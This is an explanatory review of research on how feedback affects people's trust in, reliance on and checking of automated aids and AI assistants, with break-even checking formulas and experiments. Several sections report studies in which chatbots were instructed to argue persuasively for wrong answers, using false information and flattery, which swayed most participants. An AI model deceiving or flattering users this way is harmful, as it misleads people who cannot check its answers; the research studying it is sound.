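# How feedback shapes trust in automated aids and whether people keep checking them

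## Trust, reliance, checking and feedback

An automated aid is any system that recommends, decides or produces work for a person who remains responsible for the result. Examples include smoke alarms, autopilots, software that ranks job applicants, and AI assistants that write code or summarise documents. None of them is always right, so the person has to decide how much to rely on the aid and how often to check it for mistakes. People mostly decide this from experience, by acting on an output, seeing what happens and adjusting. This works well when the consequences are quick and clear. But often they come late or never reach the person at all, and sometimes they have so many other possible causes that the person can learn little about the aid from them.

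Relying on automation too much or too little can cause harm. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, gives examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when its automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course until it ran aground. Some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost some of the benefits the machines could have provided. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, call the first kind of failure misuse and the second disuse.

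### Trust and reliance

Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that a machine or another person will help someone reach their goals when that someone is uncertain and has something to lose. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the aid's output.

Lee and See define trust as an attitude. The definition they describe as the most widely used, by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, makes it a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor that party. This is closer to an intention than to an attitude. Lee and See prefer to call trust an attitude because other factors affect whether an attitude leads to behaviour. They use a model from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour only as far as circumstances allow. An operator may trust an automatic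 controller and intend to use it, but have no time to switch it on or find that doing so is more trouble than it is worth. Workload and the operator's confidence in their own skill also affect whether trust leads to use. An experimenter who measured trust by counting how often people followed the aid would therefore be measuring all of these factors together.

Calibration is the match between a person's trust in an aid, or reliance on it, and the aid's actual reliability. Trust can be too high or too low. Lee and See add two finer measures, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how sharply trust responds to differences in capability. A user who trusts a good aid and a mediocre one about equally has poor resolution, even if their average level of trust is about right. Specificity is whether a person trusts particular functions separately. Someone who trusts an assistant's grammar but doubts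 its arithmetic has more specific trust than someone with a single opinion of the whole product.

### Checking is a third thing

Verification, or checking, means comparing an output with independent evidence, before or after acting on it. For example, a person can check whether a summary is true by comparing it with the source documents. Rereading the summary shows only whether it is plausible. Asking the assistant that wrote it whether it is sure provides weak evidence at best, because whatever caused a mistake may well also cause the assistant to say it is sure.

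Whether people check an automated aid is not a reliable sign of how much they trust it. An analyst who distrusts a forecasting tool may still paste its figures unchecked into a report that is due in ten minutes. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, make the general point that other work can draw attention away from monitoring even when trust is low. A distrustful user may also discard the output unread, losing the good outputs along with the bad. A bookkeeper may fully trust the software that matches payments to invoices and still reconcile it against the bank statement every month because that is part of the month-end routine.

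Merritt and colleagues also offer some evidence for the distinction between trust and checking, though it relies on self-reports. They asked 475 people online how often they would monitor various automated systems in imagined situations with a heavy workload. Attitudes towards monitoring had a correlation of −0.42 with complacency in those scenarios, and they predicted it over and above every other trait in the study, including a general propensity to trust machines. But the result doesn't establish much about behaviour, because nobody observed actual monitoring, and people who have just said how they feel about monitoring tend to give matching answers about how much of it they would do.

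### Complacency and automation bias

Researchers distinguish two forms of over-reliance. Complacency is monitoring the aid less often than the situation warrants and so missing a failure, as when a pilot stops glancing at the altitude while the autopilot flies. Automation bias is following wrong advice, sometimes with contrary evidence in plain view, as when a doctor drops a correct diagnosis because the software proposed another.

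*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, treats complacency and automation bias as overlapping, with attention central to both. It attributes two kinds of error to automation bias: errors of commission, where the person acts on bad advice, and errors of omission, where the person fails to act because the aid gave no prompt. Errors of omission look much like complacency. The distinction is still useful, because a complacent person never gathered the evidence that would have exposed the error, while a person with automation bias may have had it and given it too little weight. Telling a person with automation bias to look more often might not help.

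Judging complacency also requires a standard for how much monitoring is enough. Merritt and colleagues report that definitions generally agree on three elements: a person monitors an automated system, does so below an optimal or normative rate, and performs worse as a result. Some researchers have inferred complacency only when someone missed an error, which is rather circular. People who check at a sensible rate still miss an occasional failure, and those who never check may go years before a failure occurs. Comparing a person's monitoring rate with the optimal rate avoids the circularity, provided researchers can work out the optimal rate.

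### Three properties of feedback

Outcome feedback is information, after the fact, on whether the aid's output or the resulting decision was right. How much a user can learn from it depends on three properties:

- Observability: whether the user ever sees the outcome.
- Delay: the time between relying on an output and seeing what came of it.
- Attributability: how clearly the outcome can be traced to the aid rather than to the user, other people or chance.

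Four everyday cases show how widely these can vary.

| Case | Does the user see the outcome? | How soon? | Does it point to the aid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code that fails to compile | Yes, every time | Seconds | Usually, if the aid wrote the code |
| A fabricated legal citation | Only if someone looks it up | Minutes if the lawyer does, perhaps weeks if the court does | Clearly: the cited case does not exist |
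| A hiring recommendation | Only for the people hired | Months or years | Poorly: managers, colleagues and luck all play a part |
| A historical summary nobody checks | No | Never | There is no outcome to trace |

The properties vary independently. Anyone who opened the sources could trace an error in the historical summary, so the error fails as feedback only because nobody opens them. The hiring manager eventually receives plenty of information, but most of it is about other things.

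A single task can also fall into different rows for different kinds of error. If a program compiles but miscalculates a tax bill, its author gets no error message and may not learn of the mistake until a letter arrives from the tax office a year later. The compiler gives excellent feedback on code that won't compile but none on wrong calculations, and a user could easily take a successful compile as evidence that the calculations are right.

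### Kind and wicked environments

The psychologist Robin Hogarth introduced two terms for the difference between the top and bottom of that table. In *Deciding analytically or trusting your intuition?*, Hogarth (2002) describes a kind learning environment as one that gives people accurate and timely feedback, which makes their intuitive judgements accurate. In a wicked environment, feedback is missing or misleading, and people can become confident in responses that are quite wrong. This confidence is worrying because it may keep them from noticing that they have failed to learn.

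*The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) retells the story of a physician in a New York hospital in the early twentieth century who was famous for spotting typhoid fever before anyone else could. He believed he could detect the disease by feeling patients' tongues, and the patients he named later fell ill because his hands were carrying the infection from one to the next. He saw his predictions come true every time, but without attributability he mistook illnesses he had caused for successful predictions.

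Their more general account distinguishes the setting where a person learns something from the setting where they apply it. An environment is kind when the information in the two settings matches, at least roughly, and wicked when it does not. Their running example is a personnel manager who selects candidates by a test score. In one version, the manager hires only people who score above 10 and so never sees how the others would have performed. In another, the people hired get special treatment, such as excellent mentors, which improves their performance and makes the test look more accurate than it is. In a third, the pool of applicants changes without the manager noticing, so past results no longer apply to the new candidates. The same problems could arise if the manager used an automated recommendation instead of a test.

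On this account, random error alone does not make an environment wicked. If the test predicts performance imperfectly but its errors are random, more cases help. More cases may not help at all when the mismatch is systematic. For example, a manager who hires another hundred people above the cut-off still knows nothing about the people below it.

The third version, with the changed applicants, also shows that feedback can be visible, quick and traceable and still concern the wrong thing. For example, a user who has seen an AI assistant write good Python for a month has learned rather little about how it will do with case law.

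### When a check is worth its cost

None of this shows how much people should check. Checks take time, and a person who verified everything might as well have done the work alone. A simple benchmark is to compare the time a check takes with the losses it can be expected to prevent.

Suppose that a check costs *c*, catches every error, and saves *L* for each error it catches, and that a proportion *p* of outputs are wrong. Checking costs *c* on every output and saves *pL* on average. It pays when *pL* is greater than *c*, or in other words when

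*p* > *c* / *L*.

The ratio *c*/*L* is the break-even error rate. If a check takes 3 minutes and an uncaught error loses the user 180 minutes, the ratio is 3/180, or about 1.7%. Checking 100 outputs takes 300 minutes. At an error rate of 2%, the checks catch two errors and save 360 minutes, a net gain of one hour. At 1%, they save only 180 minutes, a net loss of two hours. On these figures, a person is right to stop checking an aid that errs 1% of the time, and an employer who insists on a check of every output is wasting that person's time.

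Quality engineers have long used the same rule for a different purpose. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) describes it as the "all-or-none rule" for incoming parts, taken from the statistician W. Edwards Deming's book *Out of the Crisis*. The rule is to inspect every part if the fraction of defective parts is higher than the cost of inspecting one part divided by the cost of repairing a product that contains a bad one, and to inspect none if it is lower. In one example, a television maker paid $0.30 to test each circuit, against $30 to repair a set with a faulty one, so testing would break even at a fault rate of 1%. Only 0.015% of the circuits were faulty, so the company lost almost 30 cents per circuit by testing them all. In another, a department store could inspect a transaction for $0.25, and a mistake cost $500 to correct later. The break-even error rate was 0.05%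 and the actual rate was 0.1%, so inspecting every transaction was cheaper.

The ratio excludes the cost of replacing a bad part, since the company pays it whether it finds the fault early or late. Likewise, *L* is only the extra loss from finding an error later, or never, and excludes repair work the user would have to do in either case.

The formula needs some care when applied to automated aids, because real checks miss some errors. If a check catches only a fraction *d* of the errors, the break-even error rate rises to *c*/(*dL*). In the example, a check that finds half of the errors is worthwhile only if the error rate is above 3.3%. A poor check is therefore a reason to find a better one, or sometimes to stop checking, but never to repeat the same check more often.

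The relevant *p* is also the error rate for the kind of output at hand, which an overall average can hide. Suppose an aid errs 1% of the time overall, but 8% of the time on a recognisable tenth of its work and about 0.2% on the rest. The average is below break-even and would suggest no checking. But each check on the risky tenth takes 3 minutes and saves more than 14 on average. Lee and See's specificity of trust matters here because a user with one global opinion of the aid cannot identify the outputs worth checking.

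*L* is also hard to estimate. In *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives*, a blog post on manufacturing, Baudin (2017) accepts Deming's formula but objects that damage to a company's reputation dominates the cost of letting a defect through and is hard to quantify. Any error in *L* carries over into the break-even rate. If a lawyer needs 3 minutes to look up a citation, and a fabricated one would do as much damage as losing a hundred hours of work, the break-even rate is 0.05%, so even a very reliable aid is worth checking every time.

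Users seldom know *p* either, and a record without errors does not mean that it is zero. Baudin uses Laplace's rule of succession, which assumes no prior knowledge and, after *n* good results in a row, puts the chance that the next one is bad at 1/(*n* + 2). Under this rule, a user with a break-even rate of 1/60 would need to check 59 outputs without finding an error before stopping. A user who already knew something about the aid could need more or fewer. The simple formula does not account for the evidence that checks provide about the aid.

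Deming's criterion also assumes a stable process. Papadakis, who tried it on several manufacturing cases in 1985, stresses that the process must be continuously monitored, with no batches from periods when it has gone wrong. In several of his cases, the factory never became stable enough to give up full inspection. SPC for Excel similarly warns that a company that stops inspecting must still look often enough to know that the supplier's process has not changed. When a developer replaces the model underlying an AI assistant, the process has changed, and the old error rate may no longer hold.

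A similar benchmark can change whether people are judged complacent. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculates the optimal way to divide attention in a flight simulation where one of several tasks is automated, and applies the result to data from earlier experiments. People with constant, highly reliable automation monitored inefficiently by this standard, but they became more efficient over time, which does not fit the explanation that complacency caused their poor monitoring. The best sampling strategy in this model did not depend on the automation's reliability, as it does in the break-even formula. Whether a given amount of checking counts as too little can therefore depend on which model is used.

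## What people learn when they never see the outcome

To use the break-even rule, a user has to estimate how often the aid is wrong. Users who see the outcomes can count the errors, while those who never see them can still notice whether the aid agrees with them, whether its reasons sound convincing, and whether it contradicts something they know. These clues might be enough to tell a good aid from a bad one. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, using AI advisors whose accuracy the researchers set.

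### Five conversations with an advisor

In the first experiment, 123 psychology students answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. They got 49% right, about what guessing would produce. Each student then discussed five of the questions with a chatbot, for up to five minutes per question, and answered them again. The researchers had instructed the chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.5, to argue for a particular answer as persuasively as it could, using false information if necessary.

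The advisor built a track record over the first four conversations. It argued for the right answer every time with one group of students, half the time with another, and never with the third. In the fifth conversation, it always argued against the student's own answer to a question the student had been unsure about. In each group, the advisor's answer was right for about half the students. Jones and colleagues then counted how many students switched to the advisor's answer.

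These students saw the correct answer after every conversation. In the final one, 95% of them adopted the advisor's answer if the advisor had been right in all four earlier conversations, 80% if it had been right in half of them, and 61% if it had been wrong in all four. The second experiment repeated the procedure with 128 students and no feedback. The figures were 90%, 88% and 89%, so the advisor's record made almost no difference to whether students adopted its answer.

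The two experiments took place at different times, so the students in them may have differed in other ways. A third experiment removed this problem by randomly assigning students to receive feedback or not. It also made students harder to persuade on the last question, which was now the one that each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), with the advisor always arguing for the wrong answer.

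| Final question | Feedback? | Advisor always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One the student was unsure about | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| One the student was unsure about | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| One the student had confidently right | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| One the student had confidently right | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |

The gap between the good and the bad advisor was 46 percentage points with feedback. Without it, the bad advisor did slightly better, but chance could easily explain that difference.

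Feedback also had a drawback in the third experiment. Two-thirds of the students who had seen the advisor be right four times gave up a correct answer on its advice, compared with 38% of students who had the same good advisor but no feedback. The feedback had given the first group an accurate idea of how often the advisor was right, but that didn't help them spot the one answer it got wrong.

Feedback also did not make people ignore a bad advisor. In the first experiment, 61% of students switched after the advisor's four confirmed errors, but they were so unsure of the final question that Jones and colleagues expected about 40% to switch by chance. The advisor's influence was therefore real but smaller than the raw figure suggests. When students were confident of their own answer and had seen the advisor fail every time, its 21% success rate in changing their answers was no longer clearly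 above chance.

### Reliance starts high

Students relied heavily on the advisor from the first conversation, and without feedback their reliance did not change systematically during the second experiment. Jones and colleagues had expected them to be wary at first and to defer more as the advisor proved reliable.

A fourth experiment compared AI advisors, which used a newer OpenAI model (GPT-5), with human ones. The participants were American adults recruited online, and all of them received feedback. When the advisor disagreed with them in the first conversation, 83% of people adopted the AI's answer and 50% adopted the human's. When this happened in the last conversation, 90% adopted the AI's answer if it had always been right, and 55% did if it had been right half the time. For human advisors, the record made little difference: 51% adopted the answer of one who had always been right, and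 45% that of one who had been right half the time. The human advisors were other participants, who often knew little about the questions, so their explanations may have led people to give them less credit for being right.

From this, Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in language models starts high and "is lost rather than gained". The high starting point is well supported, but the claim that trust is not gained is less certain, because in the fourth experiment most of the answers the advisors defended at the start were true, while only half were at the end. When the researchers compared conversations with the same mix of true and false answers, a good record raised the AI's success from 74% to 90%, though that result weakened when they used a broader set of first conversations as the baseline. Confirmed errors clearly reduce reliance, and confirmed successes may increase it if it is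 not already near its maximum.

The students' high initial reliance may have been reasonable. They were scoring about 50% on their own, and most people's experience of AI assistants would suggest that they answer questions like these correctly more than half the time. The students had no way of knowing that this one had instructions to mislead them. Their mistake was to treat the good and bad advisors alike, but they lacked much of the information they needed to tell them apart.

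Even without feedback, however, students in the second experiment somewhat noticed when the advisor was wrong. Asked how often it had said incorrect things, they gave an always-right advisor 3.0 out of 7 and an always-wrong one 4.0, but they followed both equally often. In the first experiment, students rated the always-wrong advisor's reliability at only 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% of them still took its final answer. Lee and See's account allows for this difference between trust and reliance. Staff surveyed about an AI tool could likewise express sensible doubts while accepting nearly everything it produced.

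Even with feedback, students learned little about why the advisor was wrong. They thought honest mistakes and deliberate deception were about equally likely, even though the advisor had been told to argue for the wrong answer every time it was wrong.

The experiments have limits that matter for everyday use. Most participants were students at one American university, none earned anything extra for a correct answer, and each had only five short conversations in a single sitting. An ordinary assistant makes mistakes by accident and seldom gets everything wrong, so its errors might be easier or harder to notice than those in the experiments. Participants also had to work without search engines or textbooks, and the researchers excluded anyone who admitted using them. The results therefore apply only to how people rely on an assistant when they can't check its answers. They don't show how often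 people would look answers up if they could, which is how someone at work could get the feedback that these experiments withheld.

### Outcomes compared with explanations

If users can't see outcomes, a designer might instead show them how the aid reached its answer. Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, compared explanations with outcome feedback. Across two experiments, 1,511 participants read descriptions of couples who had met at a speed-dating event and estimated how likely each couple was to want a second date. They then saw an AI's prediction for each couple and could revise their own. The AI was about 79% accurate.

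Some participants also saw a bar chart of the factors that most influenced the AI's predictions, either overall or for that particular couple. Some learned after each couple whether the two had gone on a second date. Others received both kinds of information or neither.

Ahn and colleagues measured reliance by the *weight of advice*, which is how far someone moves towards the advice as a fraction of the distance they could have moved:

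weight of advice = (initial prediction − final prediction) / (initial prediction − AI's prediction).

Suppose someone starts at 40% and the AI predicts 60%. The weight is 0 if they stay at 40%, 0.5 if they move to 50%, and 1 if they adopt the AI's figure. If they move past the advice to 80%, the weight is 2, and if they move away from it to 30%, the weight is −0.5.

Seeing outcomes raised the weight of advice by about 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. Explanations had at most a small effect in the first experiment and no clear effect in the second, and the result depended on how the researchers handled cases where the person and the AI already nearly agreed. Adding explanations to outcomes also made no detectable difference. Participants said the information was easy to understand, so confusion probably doesn't account for the weak effect of explanations. Users can learn from an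 explanation which factors a prediction rests on without learning how often such predictions come true.

Relying more on this AI was beneficial because it was usually more accurate than the participants. Even so, their predictions improved only a little. Errors fell in the first experiment but did not clearly fall in the second. This seems to be partly because feedback made people's responses more extreme. It raised the share of overshooting from 8.5% to 21.3% and the share of contradicting from 3.2% to 6.6%, and both reduced accuracy when they were extreme enough.

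People also reacted strongly to the latest result. When they had followed the AI and its prediction turned out to be further from the truth than their first guess, they gave its next prediction less weight. A single bad result is weak evidence about an aid that is wrong about one time in five, so these participants inferred too much from individual outcomes, even with good, immediate feedback.

### Agreement as a substitute for outcomes

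Users who get no feedback can compare the aid's answers with their own. If the aid keeps agreeing with them on things they feel sure about, they may conclude that it is accurate. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, tested this in three experiments that used predictions about speed dating.

Lu and Yin's first experiment varied how often a model agreed with people while keeping its accuracy at 70%. They used a pilot study to find 20 cases where nearly everyone made the same prediction with high confidence. That prediction was right in 14 cases and wrong in 6. One model made the usual prediction in all 20 cases, so it was right in 14. Another made it in only 8 cases (40%). It corrected all 6 common mistakes but made 6 new ones, so it was also right in 14. A third model made the usual prediction in 14 cases (70%) and was also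 right in 14.

Each of the 301 participants worked through these cases with one of the models and never learned the outcomes. They then made ten more predictions on cases that people generally found difficult, where all three models gave identical advice. People who had used the most agreeable model were more willing to change their minds to match its advice than those who had used the least agreeable one, a moderate effect of about half a standard deviation. They also thought their model was more accurate and competent, and they followed it more on the new cases both when it was right and when it was wrong.

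In the second experiment, 466 people did much the same, but between the two parts they learned the model's overall accuracy on the first 20 cases, which was either 50% or 80%. Reliance now depended on this figure, and earlier agreement had no overall effect. Participants still rated the 80% accurate model more highly if it had agreed with them more often, but they did not rely on it more. This result is one reason for interest in displays of an aid's performance.

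The third experiment varied how confident people were when they agreed or disagreed with the model. Confident disagreement lowered reliance, but only if people had also agreed with the model on cases they felt sure about. If they had been unsure in every case where they agreed, their confidence when disagreeing made no difference. Lu and Yin suggest that people who feel they know little about the task may not be alarmed when the model contradicts something they do know. This result is weaker than the others because it is based on only 308 of the 402 participants, selected afterwards to make the groups comparable.

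### When agreement is a good guide

Counting agreements can be a sensible method. Suppose that every question has two possible answers, that the user is right with probability *u* and the aid with probability *a*, and that their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the rate of agreement is

*ua* + (1 − *u*)(1 − *a*).

If the user is right 90% of the time, an aid that is right 95% of the time will agree with them on 86% of questions. An aid that is right 60% of the time will agree on 58%. A user who kept count would soon see the difference without learning any outcomes. But if the user is right only half the time, every aid will agree with them on half the questions, however accurate it is, so agreement helps people judge an aid only if they know the subject reasonably well.

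The method can also go wrong when the user knows the subject, if the user's errors and the aid's are not independent. Suppose a bookkeeper codes 100 invoices but misremembers a tax rule that applies to 20 of them. One software tool learned from the bookkeeper's past entries and makes the same 20 mistakes. Another applies the rule correctly but misreads 10 of the other 80 invoices.

| | First tool | Second tool |
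|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the bookkeeper | 100 invoices | 70 invoices |
| Correct | 80 invoices | 90 invoices |
| Bookkeeper's mistakes it corrects | 0 | 20 |

Judging by agreement, the bookkeeper would prefer the first tool, which is less accurate and can't correct any of their mistakes. They might reject the second tool, or keep it and override it whenever it disagreed, which would fix 10 of its errors but discard 20 corrections. Judging by agreement therefore leads them to rely too much on the first tool and too little on the second. Looking up the tax rule once would settle 20 of the 30 disagreements.

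### Conflicting evidence on agreement

*Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms* (Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues, 2022) reports a much weaker effect of agreement. In the experiment, 493 people predicted whether criminal defendants would be arrested again within three years, then saw an algorithm's prediction. The researchers switched between two models, each 66% accurate overall, so that the algorithm's predictions matched each participant's on nine, five or one of ten hard cases.

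Agreement had little effect on how much people later relied on the algorithm. Those who had agreed with it on five of the hard cases relied on it somewhat more than those who had agreed on one, but only if they had received no feedback. Agreeing on nine brought no further increase. Agreement did make people more confident in their own predictions. Without feedback, agreeing on five cases instead of one raised their confidence by 0.38 points on a five-point scale.

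The choice of cases may explain much of the difference from Lu and Yin's result. Lu and Yin varied agreement on cases people felt sure about, while Fogliato and colleagues varied it on cases people found hard and got right only 45% of the time. People who are wrong that often can learn almost nothing about an algorithm from whether it agrees with them, so they had reason to ignore agreement when deciding how far to rely on it. The rise in their confidence is harder to justify. It could also reduce checking, because someone who feels surer of a decision presumably sees less need to verify it, though the experiment did not measure that.

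Outcome feedback also made people rely on the algorithm less, the opposite of what Ahn and colleagues found. Among those who had seen little agreement, 76% of later predictions matched the algorithm's without feedback, and 66% did with it. The two results are compatible. Ahn and colleagues' AI usually did better than the participants, and the outcomes showed this. In the other experiment, the two models made opposite predictions in two-thirds of the practice cases, so one of them had to be wrong each time. The algorithm probably got about half of those cases wrong, and participants with feedback could see its errors. Feedback can raise reliance on an aid that does better than its users expected and lower reliance on one that does worse.

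### How convincing the answer sounds

Without evidence of whether an aid is right, people can also be swayed by how it presents its answer. In their third experiment, Jones and colleagues gave about half of the students a one-line hint naming an answer, without conversation or reasons. Without feedback, 16% to 19% of students gave up a correct answer because of a wrong hint. That share more than doubled, to between 38% and 48%, when the advisor could argue for the same kind of wrong answer.

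The researchers also found that flattery was the conversation feature most consistently associated with successful persuasion. People whom the AI flattered in its first message were more likely to end up agreeing with it, even after the researchers adjusted for how much they had disagreed at the start. Misleading statements were also associated with success, although human raters often disagreed about which statements were misleading. The researchers did not assign flattery at random, so it may not have caused the agreement. But a compliment gives users no information about whether the answer is right, so it is a poor reason for them to trust an aid more.

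An aid's expressed confidence is more complicated because it can be informative, for example if the aid is right 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence. Lu and Yin cite earlier research in which people relied on a model more when it reported a higher chance of being correct. But a user who never sees outcomes cannot tell whether the reported confidence matches the aid's actual accuracy.

### Evidence of learning without feedback

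Two earlier studies found that people could judge advisors without seeing outcomes. Partly because of these studies, Jones and colleagues had expected their students to be able to do this too.

In a 2000 study by Yaniv and Kleinberger, which Jones and colleagues describe, people estimated the dates of historical events and received advice in the form of a best guess and a range. They could use both to judge an advisor. For the signing of the American constitution, a range of 1100 to 2020 or a best guess of 1450 suggests that the advisor has little idea. A guess of 1778 might seem about right even to someone who could not have produced the date, and this vague sense of what is plausible would have served them well, since the true date is 1787.

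The clues in Yaniv and Kleinberger's task are best suited to catching large errors. If an assistant gives a population figure that is ten times too high, someone with a rough idea of the country's size may notice, but the same person probably won't notice a figure that is 8% too high. Users have much less evidence for judging an advisor that chooses between two answers, because a wrong answer can't be wildly wrong. An advisor that talks can also explain away an answer that would otherwise look odd.

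In *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, Pescetelli and Yeung (2020) propose that people weight an advisor's agreement by their own confidence. Someone who is sure of an answer treats it almost as the correct answer and judges the advisor by it. In their experiments, participants made visual judgements with advice from simulated advisors. Participants could learn how accurate an advisor was, with or without feedback, if its errors were independent of their own. When the errors were correlated, trust without feedback became distorted, as it does for the bookkeeper.

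This method could not work in Jones and colleagues' design. Each student was highly confident about all four questions in the first four conversations, but had answered two correctly and two incorrectly. The always-right advisor agreed with the two correct answers and disputed the two wrong ones, and the always-wrong advisor did the reverse. Both advisors therefore agreed with the student twice and disagreed twice. In the formula above, *u* was one half, and agreement carried no information.

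The equal persuasion rates without feedback therefore apply when people can't judge an advisor by whether it agrees with them. People using an aid in a field they know well would probably do better. But the researchers' choice of questions was only part of the problem. Across the four experiments, 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong, so even their most confident answers were a poor standard for judging an advisor on these questions.

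### When the user's own knowledge is enough

Knowledge can also protect people more directly, by helping them reject false claims from any source. The first conversation is a good test of this because the advisor has no track record yet. In the first two experiments by Jones and colleagues, students who disagreed with the advisor in that conversation adopted its answer 84% of the time when it was true and 57% of the time when it was false. These conversations were about questions the students had answered with high confidence. On the final questions, where they were unsure, they were no more likely to adopt true answers than false ones.

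The result was not consistent across experiments. In the third, the gap in the first conversation without feedback was only 65% to 59%, which could easily be chance, though there was a large gap over the first four conversations combined. The pattern is clearer in an exploratory analysis that pooled all four experiments. The AI was about equally persuasive with true and false answers when people were 50% confident in their own answer, but true answers had an advantage of about 17 percentage points when people were 90% confident.

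Nearly all of this advantage came from people who were right to begin with. As their confidence rose from 50% to 90%, the estimated chance that the AI would talk them out of the right answer fell from 82% to 60%. For people who were wrong, the same rise in confidence lowered the estimated chance that the AI would correct them by much less, from 83% to 77%, so they remained fairly easy to correct even when confident.

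The conversation also seems to have helped students tell true answers from false ones. In the third experiment, among students without feedback, one-line hints in the first four rounds were no more persuasive when they were true (25%) than when they were false (32%). In conversations, the figures were 81% for true answers and 48% for false ones. The arguments made false answers more persuasive, but a person who knows some physics may be able to find the flaw in an argument, which they can't do with a bare answer.

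This protection was limited to individual claims. Students without feedback often resisted the always-wrong advisor's false answers in the early conversations but were no more suspicious of it in the last one. Jones and colleagues suggest that the students were sure enough of their own answers to keep them, but not sure enough to conclude that the advisor was unreliable. If so, a nurse might reject an assistant's wrong dose for a drug she gives every day, then accept its dose for a drug she has never used.

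## When checking is the only way to find errors

Unlike the students in Jones and colleagues' experiments, people at work can usually get outcome feedback by checking. But this feedback is selective, meaning it appears only after some choices. An analyst who checks a figure that an AI assistant has taken from a company's accounts learns whether it is right, but if she pastes it straight into her report, she may never find out. What she learns about the assistant therefore depends on how often she checks, which in turn depends on what she has already learned.

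Models of how people learn often leave out situations where checking is the only way to find errors. Strickland and colleagues (2024) discuss models in which people learn an aid's reliability by seeing, each time, whether its decision was correct. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026), a model of what people retain from checking AI answers, excludes practice in which they cannot learn whether a verdict was right.

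### Why someone who stops checking may never start again

The argument has four premises:

1. The analyst finds out about an error only by checking the output that contains it.
2. She checks an output only if she expects the check to save more than it costs.
3. If enough checks in a row find nothing, her estimate of the error rate falls below the break-even rate.
4. Only evidence about the assistant's errors changes her estimate.

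If all four hold, she stops checking after a long enough run of checks that find no errors. She then gets no new evidence, so her estimate of the error rate stays the same and she never resumes, even if the estimate was too low all along or the assistant later gets worse. Suppose she loses three hours to each uncaught error, and a change to the underlying model raises the error rate from 1% to 5%. She now loses an average of nine minutes per unchecked output, but she sees no difference in her working day.

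The assumption that she finds errors only by checking fails when they surface in other ways. A client may ring about a wrong figure, or a balance sheet may not balance. She then learns of errors without looking for them, but only those that somebody or something else can detect. If one in ten uncaught errors came back to her, she would hear about errors as often as if she had checked a random tenth of the outputs, but she would already have lost three hours to each one.

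The other premises can also be false. Her employer may require checks whether or not they are worth the effort, and a notice that the developer has replaced the model may make her doubt that the old record still applies.

### How often a sensible user stops too soon

With a three-minute check and a three-hour loss, the break-even error rate is again 1/60. Suppose that the analyst begins by expecting errors in about 5% of outputs, but is far from sure. A Beta(1,19) distribution is a convenient way to express this. It treats her as if she had already seen 1 error and 19 correct outputs. Each error she finds adds one to the first number, and each clean check adds one to the second. After *n* clean checks and no errors, the error rate she expects is

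1 / (20 + *n*).

After 40 checks that find no error, this is exactly 1/60. A 41st lowers it to just below 1/60, and if she considers only the next output, she then stops checking.

She has updated her beliefs correctly, but she may still be wrong. If the true error rate is 3%, the chance of 41 clean checks in a row is 0.97⁴¹, so about 29% of users in her position would stop at that point. They would be stopping too soon, because at that error rate each check saves 5.4 minutes on average and takes only 3. The other 71% find at least one error and carry on, but some later have a clean run long enough to make them stop too, so about 40% of users following the same rule eventually stop. Over the next 1,000 outputs, someone who has stopped loses about 40 hours compared with someone who checks them all.

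A user who kept checking a random 10% of outputs would eventually find the mistake, but slowly. Only 0.3% of outputs would be both wrong and checked, so the user would find the first error after 333 outputs on average. By then the assistant would have made about ten errors, and the user would have missed nine of them. About one in twenty users would still have found no errors after 1,000 outputs.

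### Why it pays to check past the break-even point

Checking an output may catch an error, and it also helps the user decide whether to check later outputs. A user who considers only the next output ignores this second benefit.

After 41 clean checks, the analyst expects an error rate of 1/61. One more check takes 3 minutes and saves 2.95 minutes on average, a net loss of about three seconds. But it has a 1 in 61 chance of finding an error, which would raise her estimate to 2/62, or about 3.2%. At that rate, checking saves a net 2.8 minutes per output, or about 2,800 minutes over 1,000 further outputs. Multiplying that saving by the 1 in 61 chance of finding an error gives the information an expected value of about 46 minutes, compared with the three seconds lost. If only one more output were to come, the information would be worth slightly less than the time lost.

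She can repeat the same calculation after each clean check. With 1,000 outputs still ahead of her, checking remains worthwhile by this calculation until she has made at least 93 clean checks. The calculation covers only one more check at a time, so a full calculation could raise this number but not lower it. If the true error rate is 3%, the chance of a clean run that long is about 6%, compared with 29% for the user who stopped at 41.

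Even this user eventually stops checking, because the calculation assumes a fixed error rate. If the assistant might change, past checks that found no errors become weaker evidence over time, and at some point checking again becomes worthwhile.

### Apple tasting

Computer scientists have a formal version of the analyst's problem. In *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning*, Helmbold, Littlestone and Long (1992) defined a task in which a learner accepts or rejects a series of items and gets feedback only on the ones it accepts. The name refers to a packing plant where someone judges apples by their appearance. Grant and Leslie (2021) explain in *Apple Tasting Revisited* that tasting an apple reveals whether it is bad but also makes it unsellable, so the taster wants to taste only the bad ones. They point out that banks looking for card fraud have a similar problem, since only an investigation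 immediately shows whether a transaction was genuine.

Tasting an apple corresponds to checking an output. With the analyst's figures, the costs and the feedback look like this:

| Choice | Cost if the output is right | Cost if it is wrong | What she learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept it unchecked | 0 | 180 minutes | Nothing |
| Check it | 3 minutes | 3 minutes | Whether it was right |

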